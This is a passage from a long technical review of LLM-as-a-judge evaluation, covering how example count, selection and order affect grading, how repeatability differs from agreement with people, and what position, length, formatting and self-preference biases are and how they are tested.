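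Older evidence suggests that the last example has extra influence on graders. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had three versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade 72 essays by English learners, with a rubric but no reference answer. Yoshida used up to three graded essays as examples and tested every possible sequence of high, medium and low grades, with three draws for each sequence.

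In Yoshida's regression, ending the examples with a high-scoring essay instead of a low-scoring one raised GPT-3.5's grades by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with the number of examples at each level held constant. For GPT-4, the difference was at most 0.06 points. Ending with a low-scoring essay improved agreement with experts for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which scored too high without examples, but reduced it for the November version, which scored too low.

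The effect of the overall mix was less consistent. One version of GPT-3.5 gave slightly higher grades when more of the examples were low-scoring, the opposite of what copying the majority would produce. The mix and the last grade together explained 8% to 52% of the variation in agreement, depending on the model. Much of the rest presumably came from the particular essays.

GPT-4's steadiness might suggest that order no longer matters for strong models, but GPT-5 nano's results are a reason to test that.

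### Best-rated, worst-rated and disputed examples

Researchers have also tried to pick examples deliberately. For a 2023 competition on reference-free grading, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Which is better?*, gave open models one graded summary from SummEval before each summary they had to score. It was either a best-rated summary with a 5 or a worst-rated one with a 1. Some prompts also included a written reason for the grade, which GPT-4 had generated. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of summaries the judge and people put in the same order:

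| Example in the prompt | Orca-7B | Orca-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.347 | 0.447 |
| Worst-rated | 0.176 | 0.369 |
| Worst-rated, with reasons | 0.231 | 0.390 |
| Best-rated | 0.285 | 0.409 |
| Best-rated, with reasons | 0.273 | 0.413 |

Every kind of example lowered the correlation, and worst-rated examples lowered it most. Kim and colleagues noticed that best-rated examples raised the judge's scores, and most SummEval summaries have high human scores. But higher scores alone can't explain a change in rank correlation. A single example can't show both ends of the scale, so this test provides little evidence about balanced sets of examples.

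Giving reasons with an example improved explanations more than scores. In another test, Orca-13B had to explain each score, and the researchers checked 36 of its explanations. Adding a best-rated example with reasons raised the share of sound explanations from 50% to 69% and cut the share with invented details from 36% to 6%. The correlation between the model's scores and people's scores rose only from 0.422 to 0.433, still below what the model reached with no example and no explanation.

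Texts that people disagree about might be more informative than clear cases, since they show where the graders draw the line. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) tested this on detecting toxic language in social media posts, not on grading generated text. They gave six models 20 examples, always ten toxic and ten harmless. The examples were the most disputed posts, posts with a middling level of disagreement for their dataset, or random posts, and they were either grouped by label or shuffled.

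The researchers conclude that middling examples generally work best. Grouped by label, these had the highest average F1 over the five datasets, 0.683, followed by the most disputed posts in shuffled order at 0.681. Averaging the published results for the other conditions gives 0.673 and 0.675 for random examples and 0.573 for no examples. The six ways of choosing and ordering examples ranged only from 0.667 to 0.683, so including examples mattered far more than how the researchers chose or ordered them. Some of the gain over zero-shot came from better formatting, since one model failed to follow the answer format in up to 84% of its zero-shot answers and the scoring counted those as "harmless".

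Similar examples may work better. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports that GPT-4 graded essays consistently better when shown the three most similar graded essays than when shown three random ones from different quality levels. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which is about judging whether documents answer a search query, cites an earlier study that compared seven selection strategies and recommended using many examples from the same query as the document being judged. That study tested only one small model, and supplying graded examples for every query is impractical when there are many queries.

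Choosing examples by similarity makes the effect of their number harder to study. Each added example is less similar to the essay being graded than the ones before it, so the examples in a longer prompt are less relevant on average. If agreement levels off, the judge may have learned all it can from examples, or the pool may have no close matches left.

The wording of the examples also matters. Zhang, Yuan and Zhao (2024), in *TALEC*, used GPT-4 to check answers from a car-industry application for faults such as repetition or refusing to answer. They found that the judge copied the style of its examples. When only the explanations for faulty answers had an early "but" or "however", the judge in effect settled on a verdict before it had explained anything. Writing both kinds of example in the same format raised the Spearman correlation with human judgments from 0.57 to 0.68 for generated titles.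 The paper reports an improvement on all four of its tasks, but its own figures show that the correlation for knowledge questions fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

### How to test the number of examples

A fair test has to change the count while keeping as much else as possible the same. For a pass/fail judge, it could work like this:

1. Split the human-graded texts into a pool of possible examples and a test set. Put all texts about the same source on the same side of the split.
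2. Choose the counts, such as 0, 2, 4 and 8, and keep half of the examples passing and half failing at every count above zero.
3. Draw eight examples from the pool. Use two of them for the smallest set, add two more to make four, and then add the last four. Keep the mix of topics as steady as possible.
4. Shuffle the examples separately at each count, and try more than one order.
5. Grade the same test items at every count, with the same model, instructions and scale.
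6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new draws, and report the average change and its spread.

Small example counts deserve the most attention because Omar and colleagues found that results mostly level off after three to five examples. One-example prompts can be included, but they can't balance passing and failing examples, so half the draws should use a passing example and half a failing one, with results reported separately.

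Step 3 makes the sets nested, meaning that each larger set contains the smaller one. A lucky or unlucky example then affects both counts, and part of its effect cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. If $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_8$ are the standard deviations of the results across draws with two and eight examples, and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the change is

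$$\text{Var}(\Delta) = \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_8^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_2\sigma_8$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 3 points. With unrelated sets, ρ is 0 and the change has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If nesting raises ρ to 0.6, that standard deviation falls to 2.7 points. Measuring the average change to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, would then take about 10 draws instead of 20.

The shuffling in step 4 matters because the obvious way to build a longer prompt is to add new examples at the end. The last example's grade would then change with the number of examples, and Yoshida's results suggest that some judges would react to that grade. Averaging over several orders also keeps the effect of one bad order from being mistaken for the effect of the number of examples.

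Given the results of Ahmad and colleagues, an even split of passing and failing examples is the safe choice. But if 90% of real texts pass, an even split might make a judge too strict, while a 90/10 split might raise agreement simply by leading it to pass almost everything. Anyone concerned about this can run the whole test at both mixes, but should keep each mix fixed as the number of examples rises.

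Each example adds text, so prompt length can't stay fixed. A useful control is to include the same example texts without their grades. If agreement falls by the same amount with and without the grades, the extra text is probably the cause.

Careful studies usually test the judge on items that were not used as examples in its prompt. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) took examples for a story judge from 20% of a set of 97 stories and checked the judge on the other 80%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the sentences in their prompts out of the evaluation. The split by source in step 1 is easier to overlook. SummEval has 16 summaries of every article, so a random split would put summaries of the same article in both the prompt and the test.

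If someone rewrites the examples after looking at the results, they need a third set of texts for the final check. *TALEC* used one. On knowledge questions, its full method had a correlation with human judgments of 0.86 on the texts used to improve the examples and 0.71 on new ones. On search questions, the correlation was higher on the new texts (0.94 against 0.86), so the difference between the two sets isn't only due to tuning. If several numbers of examples are compared, the best one also needs checking on new texts, because its result is probably partly luck.

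For D draws, the average change and its standard error are

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Delta_d, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_\Delta}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $\Delta_d$ is the change in draw d, averaged over its orders, and $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of those changes. Both the standard deviation and the standard error belong in the results. The standard error shows how well the test has pinned down the average effect. The standard deviation matters more to someone who will write one prompt and use it for months, because it shows how far a single set of examples may be from that average.

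The standard error doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of test items, because every draw uses the same ones. Even a hundred draws on 50 summaries would leave doubt about how the results apply to other summaries. Omar and colleagues include that uncertainty in their panel test by resampling the test items as well. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four draws. That is a sensible minimum for noticing that results vary, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

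## Whether a judge repeats its own scores, from zero to hundreds of demonstrations

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a judge given the same prompt twice can return a 3 the first time and a 4 the second. Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same grade when the prompt is repeated. Papers also call this consistency, self-consistency or agreement, so it is easy to confuse with how often the judge agrees with people.

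### A judge that always answers 4

A judge that gives every text a 4 is perfectly repeatable, but its scores carry no information about the texts. Its kappa would be 0, like that of the earlier judge that gave every text a 3.

The share of exact repeats hides this problem, but a measure based on variance exposes it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* defines reliability as the share of the variance that comes from the signal. For a judge that scores each text several times, this becomes

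$$R = \frac{V_{\text{text}}}{V_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{run}}}$$

where V_text is the variance between texts in the judge's long-run average scores, and V_run is the variance between runs on the same text. For the judge that always answers 4, both are zero, so R has no value. Krippendorff's alpha between two of its runs is undefined for the same reason.

Changing the texts can also expose such a judge. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, checks whether scores stay stable when an edit preserves meaning and whether they change when an edit alters it. A judge that always answers 4 would pass the first check but fail the second.

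Repeatability still matters, because random variation between runs lowers a judge's agreement with people. If that variation has nothing to do with quality, the expected correlation with human scores is

$$r_{\text{one run}} = r_{\text{noise-free}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

Suppose a judge's noise-free scores would correlate with people's at 0.6, and R, the correlation between two runs of the judge on the same texts, is 0.5. A single run would then correlate with people's scores at about 0.42. Averaging four runs would raise R to 0.8 and the correlation with people's scores to 0.54. More runs cannot raise it above 0.6, because averaging reduces random error but not systematic error.

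### Up to 512 examples that the judge graded itself

Song, Zheng and Luo measured repeatability in the study that used the most demonstrations, *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help Long-Context LLM Judges?* (2024). They tested GPT-4o with up to 128 demonstrations, and up to 512 in a 2025 revision. The judge dates from May 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

GPT-4o scored answers to school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K on a scale from 1 to 10. Without demonstrations, nearly half of its scores changed from one run to the next. Asking for the score before or after the explanation made almost no difference. The main experiment then worked like this:

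1. Llama 3 70B answered the problems, and GPT-4o graded answers from the training part of the collection without any demonstrations. These graded answers became the pool of examples.
2. The researchers drew nested sets of examples at random for each test item.
3. GPT-4o graded 200 test answers twice at each number of demonstrations.
4. The researchers counted how many answers received the same score both times.

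The revised paper calls its two kinds of prompt "with reference" and "without reference". "Reference" here means the reasons GPT-4o wrote when it graded the examples, which are included in the "with reference" prompt. The paper doesn't describe showing the judge the correct answers.

Repeatability rose with the number of graded examples but stopped improving at 256 and 512. The earlier version reported the same levelling-off at 64 and 128, so the plateau may start well before 256. With 200 test answers and a repeat rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so it is hard to say exactly where the rise stops.

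In one version of the prompt, GPT-4o saw many questions and answers without grades, followed by a few graded examples. Repeatability depended on the number of graded examples, and adding more ungraded ones made little difference. This is evidence that the grades caused the improvement, rather than the longer prompt alone.

Some of the improvement may still be due to chance. Llama 3 70B is good at school maths, so most of its answers probably deserved high scores, as did most of the examples. If the examples led GPT-4o to bunch its scores near the top of the scale, more scores would match by chance. The researchers counted how often the scores matched without correcting for this.

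It is also unclear whether both runs used the same examples. If they did, the test doesn't measure how much the scores vary when the examples change.

### GPT-4o as the judge of its own evaluations

Song and colleagues also concluded that the evaluations got better with more demonstrations. They showed GPT-4o two evaluations of the same answer, one written with demonstrations and one without, and asked which was better. The evaluations written with demonstrations won more often as the number of demonstrations rose, and this continued at 256 and 512, where repeatability had stopped rising.

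The researchers averaged over both orders of the evaluations and both ways of labelling them, so a preference for one position or letter is unlikely to explain the result. But the same model, GPT-4o, wrote the examples, wrote both evaluations and chose the winner. If it misses a wrong step when grading an answer, it may well miss it again when reading an evaluation that also missed it. It may also prefer evaluations that resemble the ones it usually writes, and hundreds of examples of its own grading would probably increase that resemblance.

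The comparison used no human grades, so it can't show that the scores moved closer to people's. Every GSM8K problem has a known answer, so without collecting any human grades, the researchers could have tested whether correct answers scored higher than wrong ones and whether the gap grew with more demonstrations. The paper doesn't report such a test.

Song and colleagues argue that a judge doesn't need to be fully accurate, because highly repeatable scores may be enough to compare systems fairly. This works if the judge's errors affect every system equally. Suppose system X deserves an average of 6 and system Y deserves a 5, but the judge adds two points for detailed working, which only Y's answers show. Every run would then wrongly put Y ahead by 7 to 6.

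### How self-made examples can repeat an error

In a hypothetical example, people would give a 4 to an answer that reaches the right number through a wrong step, while a judge without demonstrations would give it a 9 on 60% of runs and a 4 on the other 40%. Two independent runs would then give the same score 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

Now the researcher grades many similar answers with this judge and puts the graded answers in its prompt. About 60% of them have a grade of 9. If the judge then favors the more common grade and gives a 9 on 95% of runs, the chance that two runs give the same grade rises to about 90%, but the judge's agreement with people falls from 40% to 5%.

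The same process would help if people also thought the answer deserved a 9. Agreement would then rise from 60% to 95%, much as it would if the judge took a majority vote over many runs. Self-made examples can therefore strengthen whatever the judge already tends to do, so whether they improve its grades depends on how often that tendency is right.

The practice of using model-written reasons as examples comes from problem solving, where researchers can keep only the solutions that reach the correct final answer. Song and colleagues describe no similar filter for the grades, and one would be hard to build without human grades or known answers.

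*MAPLE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding examples labelled by a model, because collecting hundreds of human labels is expensive. The method is for language tasks in general, so it doesn't settle whether a judge's own grades are good enough to use as examples.

### Two judges that repeated themselves and disagreed with people

A judge can be highly repeatable without demonstrations. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers. The judges saw the question, the answer and a rubric, and the paper describes no demonstrations or reference answers.

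| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Mean signed error, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Correlation with people, factual questions | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with people, maths | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Llama repeated its scores more often than Qwen and agreed with people less. The margins of error for the two overall correlations overlap, but Llama's mean absolute error was clearly larger. Both judges were lenient, and their signed and absolute errors together show that overscoring accounts for about 92% of Llama's total error and 76% of Qwen's. Averaging the three runs couldn't correct this because the runs were nearly identical.

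Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the low correlations either. Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is remarkably high for separate ratings of open-ended answers. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.53, more closely than either judge's did with the human scores, so agreement between judges would have been misleading here as well.

GPT-2, a very small and old model, wrote all the answers, and the judges are old too, so the correlations may be a poor guide to how current judges handle current text. But the gap between repeating a score and getting it right doesn't depend on the models' age.

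Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The judges repeat the exact score so often on a 101-point scale that it suggests a temperature at or near zero, where the model takes the most likely token every time. Song and colleagues don't report the temperature for GPT-4o, their judge, either. The difference between their zero-shot result and Tiwari's could come from this setting as much as from the models or tasks. Anyone who only wants repeatable scores can lower the temperature, which takes much less computation than adding hundreds of examples.

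### Repeatability across 17 judges

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero, partly because of small numerical differences in how servers run the model. In *Reliability without Validity*, published in June 2026, Norman and colleagues ran judges three to five times on the same pairs of answers at temperature zero, with caching turned off so that no run could return a stored verdict. Krippendorff's alpha between runs averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels reflect objective correctness. They also cite earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero but as few as 70% at a temperature of one.

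The next table compares repeatability, measured as alpha between runs, with kappa against each benchmark's labels:

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Repeatability, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.41 | 0.979 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.51 | 0.978 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.49 | 0.974 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.47 | 0.892 | 0.28 |
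| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 0.49 | 0.878 | 0.55 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.43 | 0.878 | 0.72 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on both benchmarks, yet its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest of the 21 judges in the study. Part of the reason is that it often favoured an answer because of its position, and a consistent bias produces repeatable verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 was less repeatable but was right far more often.

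Across the 17 judges with published repeatability figures, the Spearman correlation between repeatability and kappa is about 0.02 on MT-Bench and 0.37 on JudgeBench. Leaving out Qwen raises the JudgeBench figure to about 0.62. Stronger judges seem to be somewhat more repeatable on hard questions, but Qwen is an exception, so choosing a judge by its repeatability would be risky. The MT-Bench figure is less informative because the judges' kappas there were close together.

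Norman and colleagues used the same prompt template throughout and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Their results therefore don't show how demonstrations or longer reasoning would change repeatability.

Repeatability results also apply only to the model tested. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change the scores of unchanged answers. They compared Qwen 3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax's models. Moving to the next larger or newer judge brought a robust gain only once, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Companies can also update hosted models without announcing it, so a judge that repeats its scores today may not repeat them next month.

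### When scores and choices contradict each other

A judge can repeat its scores and still contradict itself when the format changes. It might give answer A a 7 and answer B a 6, then choose B when it compares the two directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The test has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

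Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They then checked whether the answer with the higher average was also the one that the judge preferred in a direct comparison:

| Judge | Scores match choices, easy | Scores match choices, hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 40.3% |
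| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 53.1% | 20.2% |

The hard figures are below the 50% that coin flips would give without ties. Ties between bunched scores probably explain much of this. It could also be true, as Feng and colleagues suggest, that judges have a poorly calibrated internal scale for direct scoring, while a comparison gives them something concrete to work with.

Demonstrations might help with this problem if they gave the judge a fixed standard. The same study didn't test this, but it did have judges write one rubric per question and use it for every comparison between the answers. This reduced contradictions within pairs by 16% and contradictions across a question's whole set of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11%. The researchers think that judges otherwise change their criteria depending on which answers they see.

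The paper also makes the best case for treating consistency as a sign of accuracy. Across 13 judges, its two measures of contradiction had Spearman correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on benchmarks with known labels. This makes sense because a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once. More generally, a judge must have made at least as many errors as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to remove its contradictions.

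That minimum can be far too low. A judge that calls every pair a tie is always consistent and would get a perfect score on both measures, just as the judge that always answers 4 has perfect repeatability. The correlation is still useful for comparing ordinary judges, which do distinguish between answers, but it would be less useful for measuring the effect of demonstrations if they made the judge call more ties.

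### Hundreds of demonstrations and human grades

No later study seems to have tested whether a judge agrees better with people as the number of demonstrations rises into the hundreds. Omar and colleagues compared judges with human graders but used at most 15 examples, while Song and colleagues used up to 512 but no human grades. Related work makes it hard to rule out such a study. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), for example, simulates individual people's preferences using demonstration data from each evaluator.

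The benefit of hundreds of human-graded examples is hard to predict from other research. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how much judges use the information in their prompts. A few examples are enough to show the format and the possible grades, so to benefit from 512 examples instead of eight, a judge would have to learn something subtler, such as how the graders treat rare kinds of mistake.

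The choice and order of examples still matter in large sets. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that both significantly affect performance on reasoning tasks, and that adding examples changes performance differently on those tasks than on others. Adding examples might therefore affect a judge that checks proofs differently from one that rates the tone of emails.

In a direct test, people could grade several hundred texts, and the judge could grade the same texts without demonstrations. The researcher would then build prompts that differ only in whose grades they show, and measure how repeatable the judge's scores are on new texts and how closely they agree with people's. If both kinds of prompt made the scores more repeatable, but only the human grades brought them closer to people's, the judge's own grades would mostly be reinforcing its existing scoring tendencies.

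## Position, length and self-preference biases in judges

A judge may give the same wrong verdict every time because something other than quality influences it, such as which of two answers comes first. Researchers test for such a bias by changing that factor while keeping the quality of the texts the same, then checking whether the grade changes.

| Bias | Test | Sign of the bias | Where it matters |
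|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the two texts | The judge picks the same slot both times | Pairwise comparison |
| Option label | Keep the order but swap the names, such as A and B | The verdict follows the name | Pairwise comparison |
| Length | Pad a text without adding content | The padded version wins or scores higher | Both formats |
| Self-preference | Compare the judge's grades of its own and other texts with human grades | It overrates its own texts by more | Both formats |
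| Leniency | Count the bad texts it accepts and the good texts it rejects | It accepts a large share of the bad ones | Direct scoring |

Leniency matters little in pairwise comparison, because adding a point to both texts' scores doesn't change which one ranks higher. Position bias normally requires two texts in the prompt, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also reports it in rubric-based judging, where the score descriptions are listed in some order.

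Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 10 of the 12 biases in *Justice or Prejudice?*, including length bias, only with pairwise comparisons. But a bias can also affect formats other than the one used to test it. For example, a judge that scores one text at a time could also reward padding.

### What the tests can confuse

The first answer in a prompt is usually called A, even after the two answers are swapped, so a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same results as one that always picks the answer called A. Zheng and colleagues separated these two biases by renaming the assistants in their prompt. With the original names, Claude-v1 picked the first answer in both orders on 75.0% of pairs. With the new names, this fell to 11.2%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's figure barely changed, from 30.0% to 28.7%.

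A judge that answers at random will also change its verdict after many swaps, but it should favour each slot about equally often. How often a judge favours each slot is therefore more informative than how often its verdict changes.

For self-preference, high grades for a model's own texts aren't enough evidence. The model may write well, or it may overrate everything. Human grades can account for both:

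$$\text{self-preference} = (\bar j_{\text{own}} - \bar h_{\text{own}}) - (\bar j_{\text{other}} - \bar h_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose a judge gives its own summaries an average score of 4.6 when people give them 4.1, and gives other models' summaries 4.2 when people give them 3.9. It overrates its own by 0.5 points and the others by 0.3, so its self-preference, the difference between the two, is 0.2 points.

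Raw error counts can make a lenient judge look strict. If a judge wrongly rejects 9 of 90 good texts and wrongly accepts 6 of 10 bad ones, most of its errors are rejections. But it rejects only 10% of the good texts and accepts 60% of the bad ones, so it would be a poor filter for bad text.

### The 2023 test with three demonstrations

Zheng and colleagues seem to have run the only direct test of whether demonstrations reduce position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 MT-Bench questions twice to produce pairs of similar answers. Three judges compared each pair in both orders without a reference answer. The few-shot prompt added three demonstrations, one for each possible verdict.

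| Judge | Demonstrations | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first slot | Favoured second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 0 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 3 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |

The remaining cases are answers in the wrong format. Claude-v1's improvement is far too large to be chance, but GPT-4 improved by only ten questions and GPT-3.5 by seven. The changes in the direction of bias are clearer. GPT-4 no longer favoured the first slot overall, while GPT-3.5 went from strongly favouring the first slot to moderately favouring the second.

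GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same even though its verdicts became more consistent. This can happen because consistency can improve without changing agreement. Suppose GPT-4 picks a different winner on ten pairs when the answers are swapped. It matches the human choice in only one of the two orders, so it agrees with people half the time. If demonstrations make all ten verdicts stable, but five favor the answer people prefer and five favor the other, GPT-4 still agrees with people half the time.

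The two measurements also used different pairs of answers. In the position test, both answers came from the same model, while the comparison with people used answers from six models of very different ability. GPT-4 was already 98.8% consistent when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so the demonstrations had little position bias to remove from pairs like that. In one version of the comparison with people, inconsistent verdicts also counted as ties, so turning an inconsistent verdict into a stable tie would not change that result.

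The judge models are now old. The test used only one set of three examples, so it can't show whether one would have been enough or whether ten would have helped more.

### Position bias in newer judges

Position bias is still large when two texts are similar. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The summaries were of nearly equal length, and the judges saw the article but no reference summary. When the judges had to pick a winner, they favoured the same slot in both orders this often:

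| Judge | Article before summaries: first slot | Article before summaries: second slot | Article after summaries: first slot | Article after summaries: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. Each slot kept its letter in both layouts, so a fixed preference for the letter A can't explain this change. The study didn't include demonstrations, which would add other articles and summaries to the prompt and might change the favoured slot again.

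The same judge can also favour different slots in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. In a swap test on SummEval in *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot in both orders 273 times and the first slot in both orders 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, with 68 for the second slot and 38 for the first.

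*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first on 87% of 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Gemma 4 did so on 84% and GPT-OSS-120b on 80%.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion after testing five judges in 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B). Their position bias was at most 0.04, where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the first slot. But this test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. On real MT-Bench pairs, counting a verdict as a tie whenever the two orders disagreed raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points, so at least that share of verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Some of those changes may have been random.

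Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't detect a difference in quality. GPT-4's 2023 results fit this explanation, since its verdicts were far more consistent when one answer was clearly better. The evidence from the summaries is weaker, because pairs with inconsistent verdicts were barely more similar than pairs with consistent ones.

### Length and formatting

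Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The winner was 13 to 14 words longer on average. When the two summaries were nearly equal in length, the longer one won 57%. The 74% figure isn't a pure measure of bias, since a longer summary may contain more useful information. Rewriting the summaries to control their length could also have changed their content.

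Soumik separated length from content more directly. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
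| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error can be almost 0.3, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude with the plain prompt could be due to chance. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-down version with real content removed. With the plain prompt, the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful, but some also rewarded padding.

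In a harder test of length bias, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) paired a longer, wrong answer to a maths problem, with its working shown, with the correct number alone (*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*). Across eight judges, removing the working from the correct answer turned a right verdict into a wrong one in 31.3% of cases. This is partly because judges prefer to see the working, which is often reasonable. On the same kind of pairs, Yin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120b chose the correct answer about 95% of the time, and Gemma 4 chose it 76% of the time.

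Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and bullet points, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when Yin and colleagues gave the wrong answer better formatting, their newer judges still chose the correct one 91% to 98% of the time. Formatting may therefore matter most when the answers differ little in other ways.

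### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. The researchers had too little data to tell whether this was self-preference. Later studies suggest that much of the apparent self-preference has another cause.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, studied cases where a judge compared its own worse answer with a better one from another model. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it, so as a control, the researchers replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from a third model and measured how much less often the judge chose it.

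On a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, almost exactly what it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own 62.0%, which was 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models'. Across all the experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. That average seems to include models that favoured other models' bad answers, so it understates the problem for models like Qwen2.5 72B.

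Telling a judge who wrote a text can bias its score. In Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, self-preference disappeared when judges scored selections without knowing who had made them. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Removing authorship labels is an easy precaution for both direct scoring and pairwise comparison.

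*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites work suggesting that judges favour text they find predictable, which often includes their own. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, however, GPT-OSS-120b judged summaries that included its own and showed no overall preference for them compared with the other judges.

### Remedies that need no demonstrations

The simplest remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the two answers. Zheng and colleagues declared an answer the winner only if it won both times, and otherwise called a tie. They suggest that randomizing the order of each pair can be enough when comparing two systems over many questions.

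Calling a tie when the two orders disagree discards information about how close each verdict was. *TrustJudge* adds up the probabilities from both orders. Suppose a judge gives summary X a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Summary Y gets 25% and 55% in those same orders, and a tie gets 5% each time. The written verdicts would be X and then Y, but the totals are 1.10 for X, 0.80 for Y and 0.10 for a tie, so X wins. This method requires two calls and access to the token probabilities.

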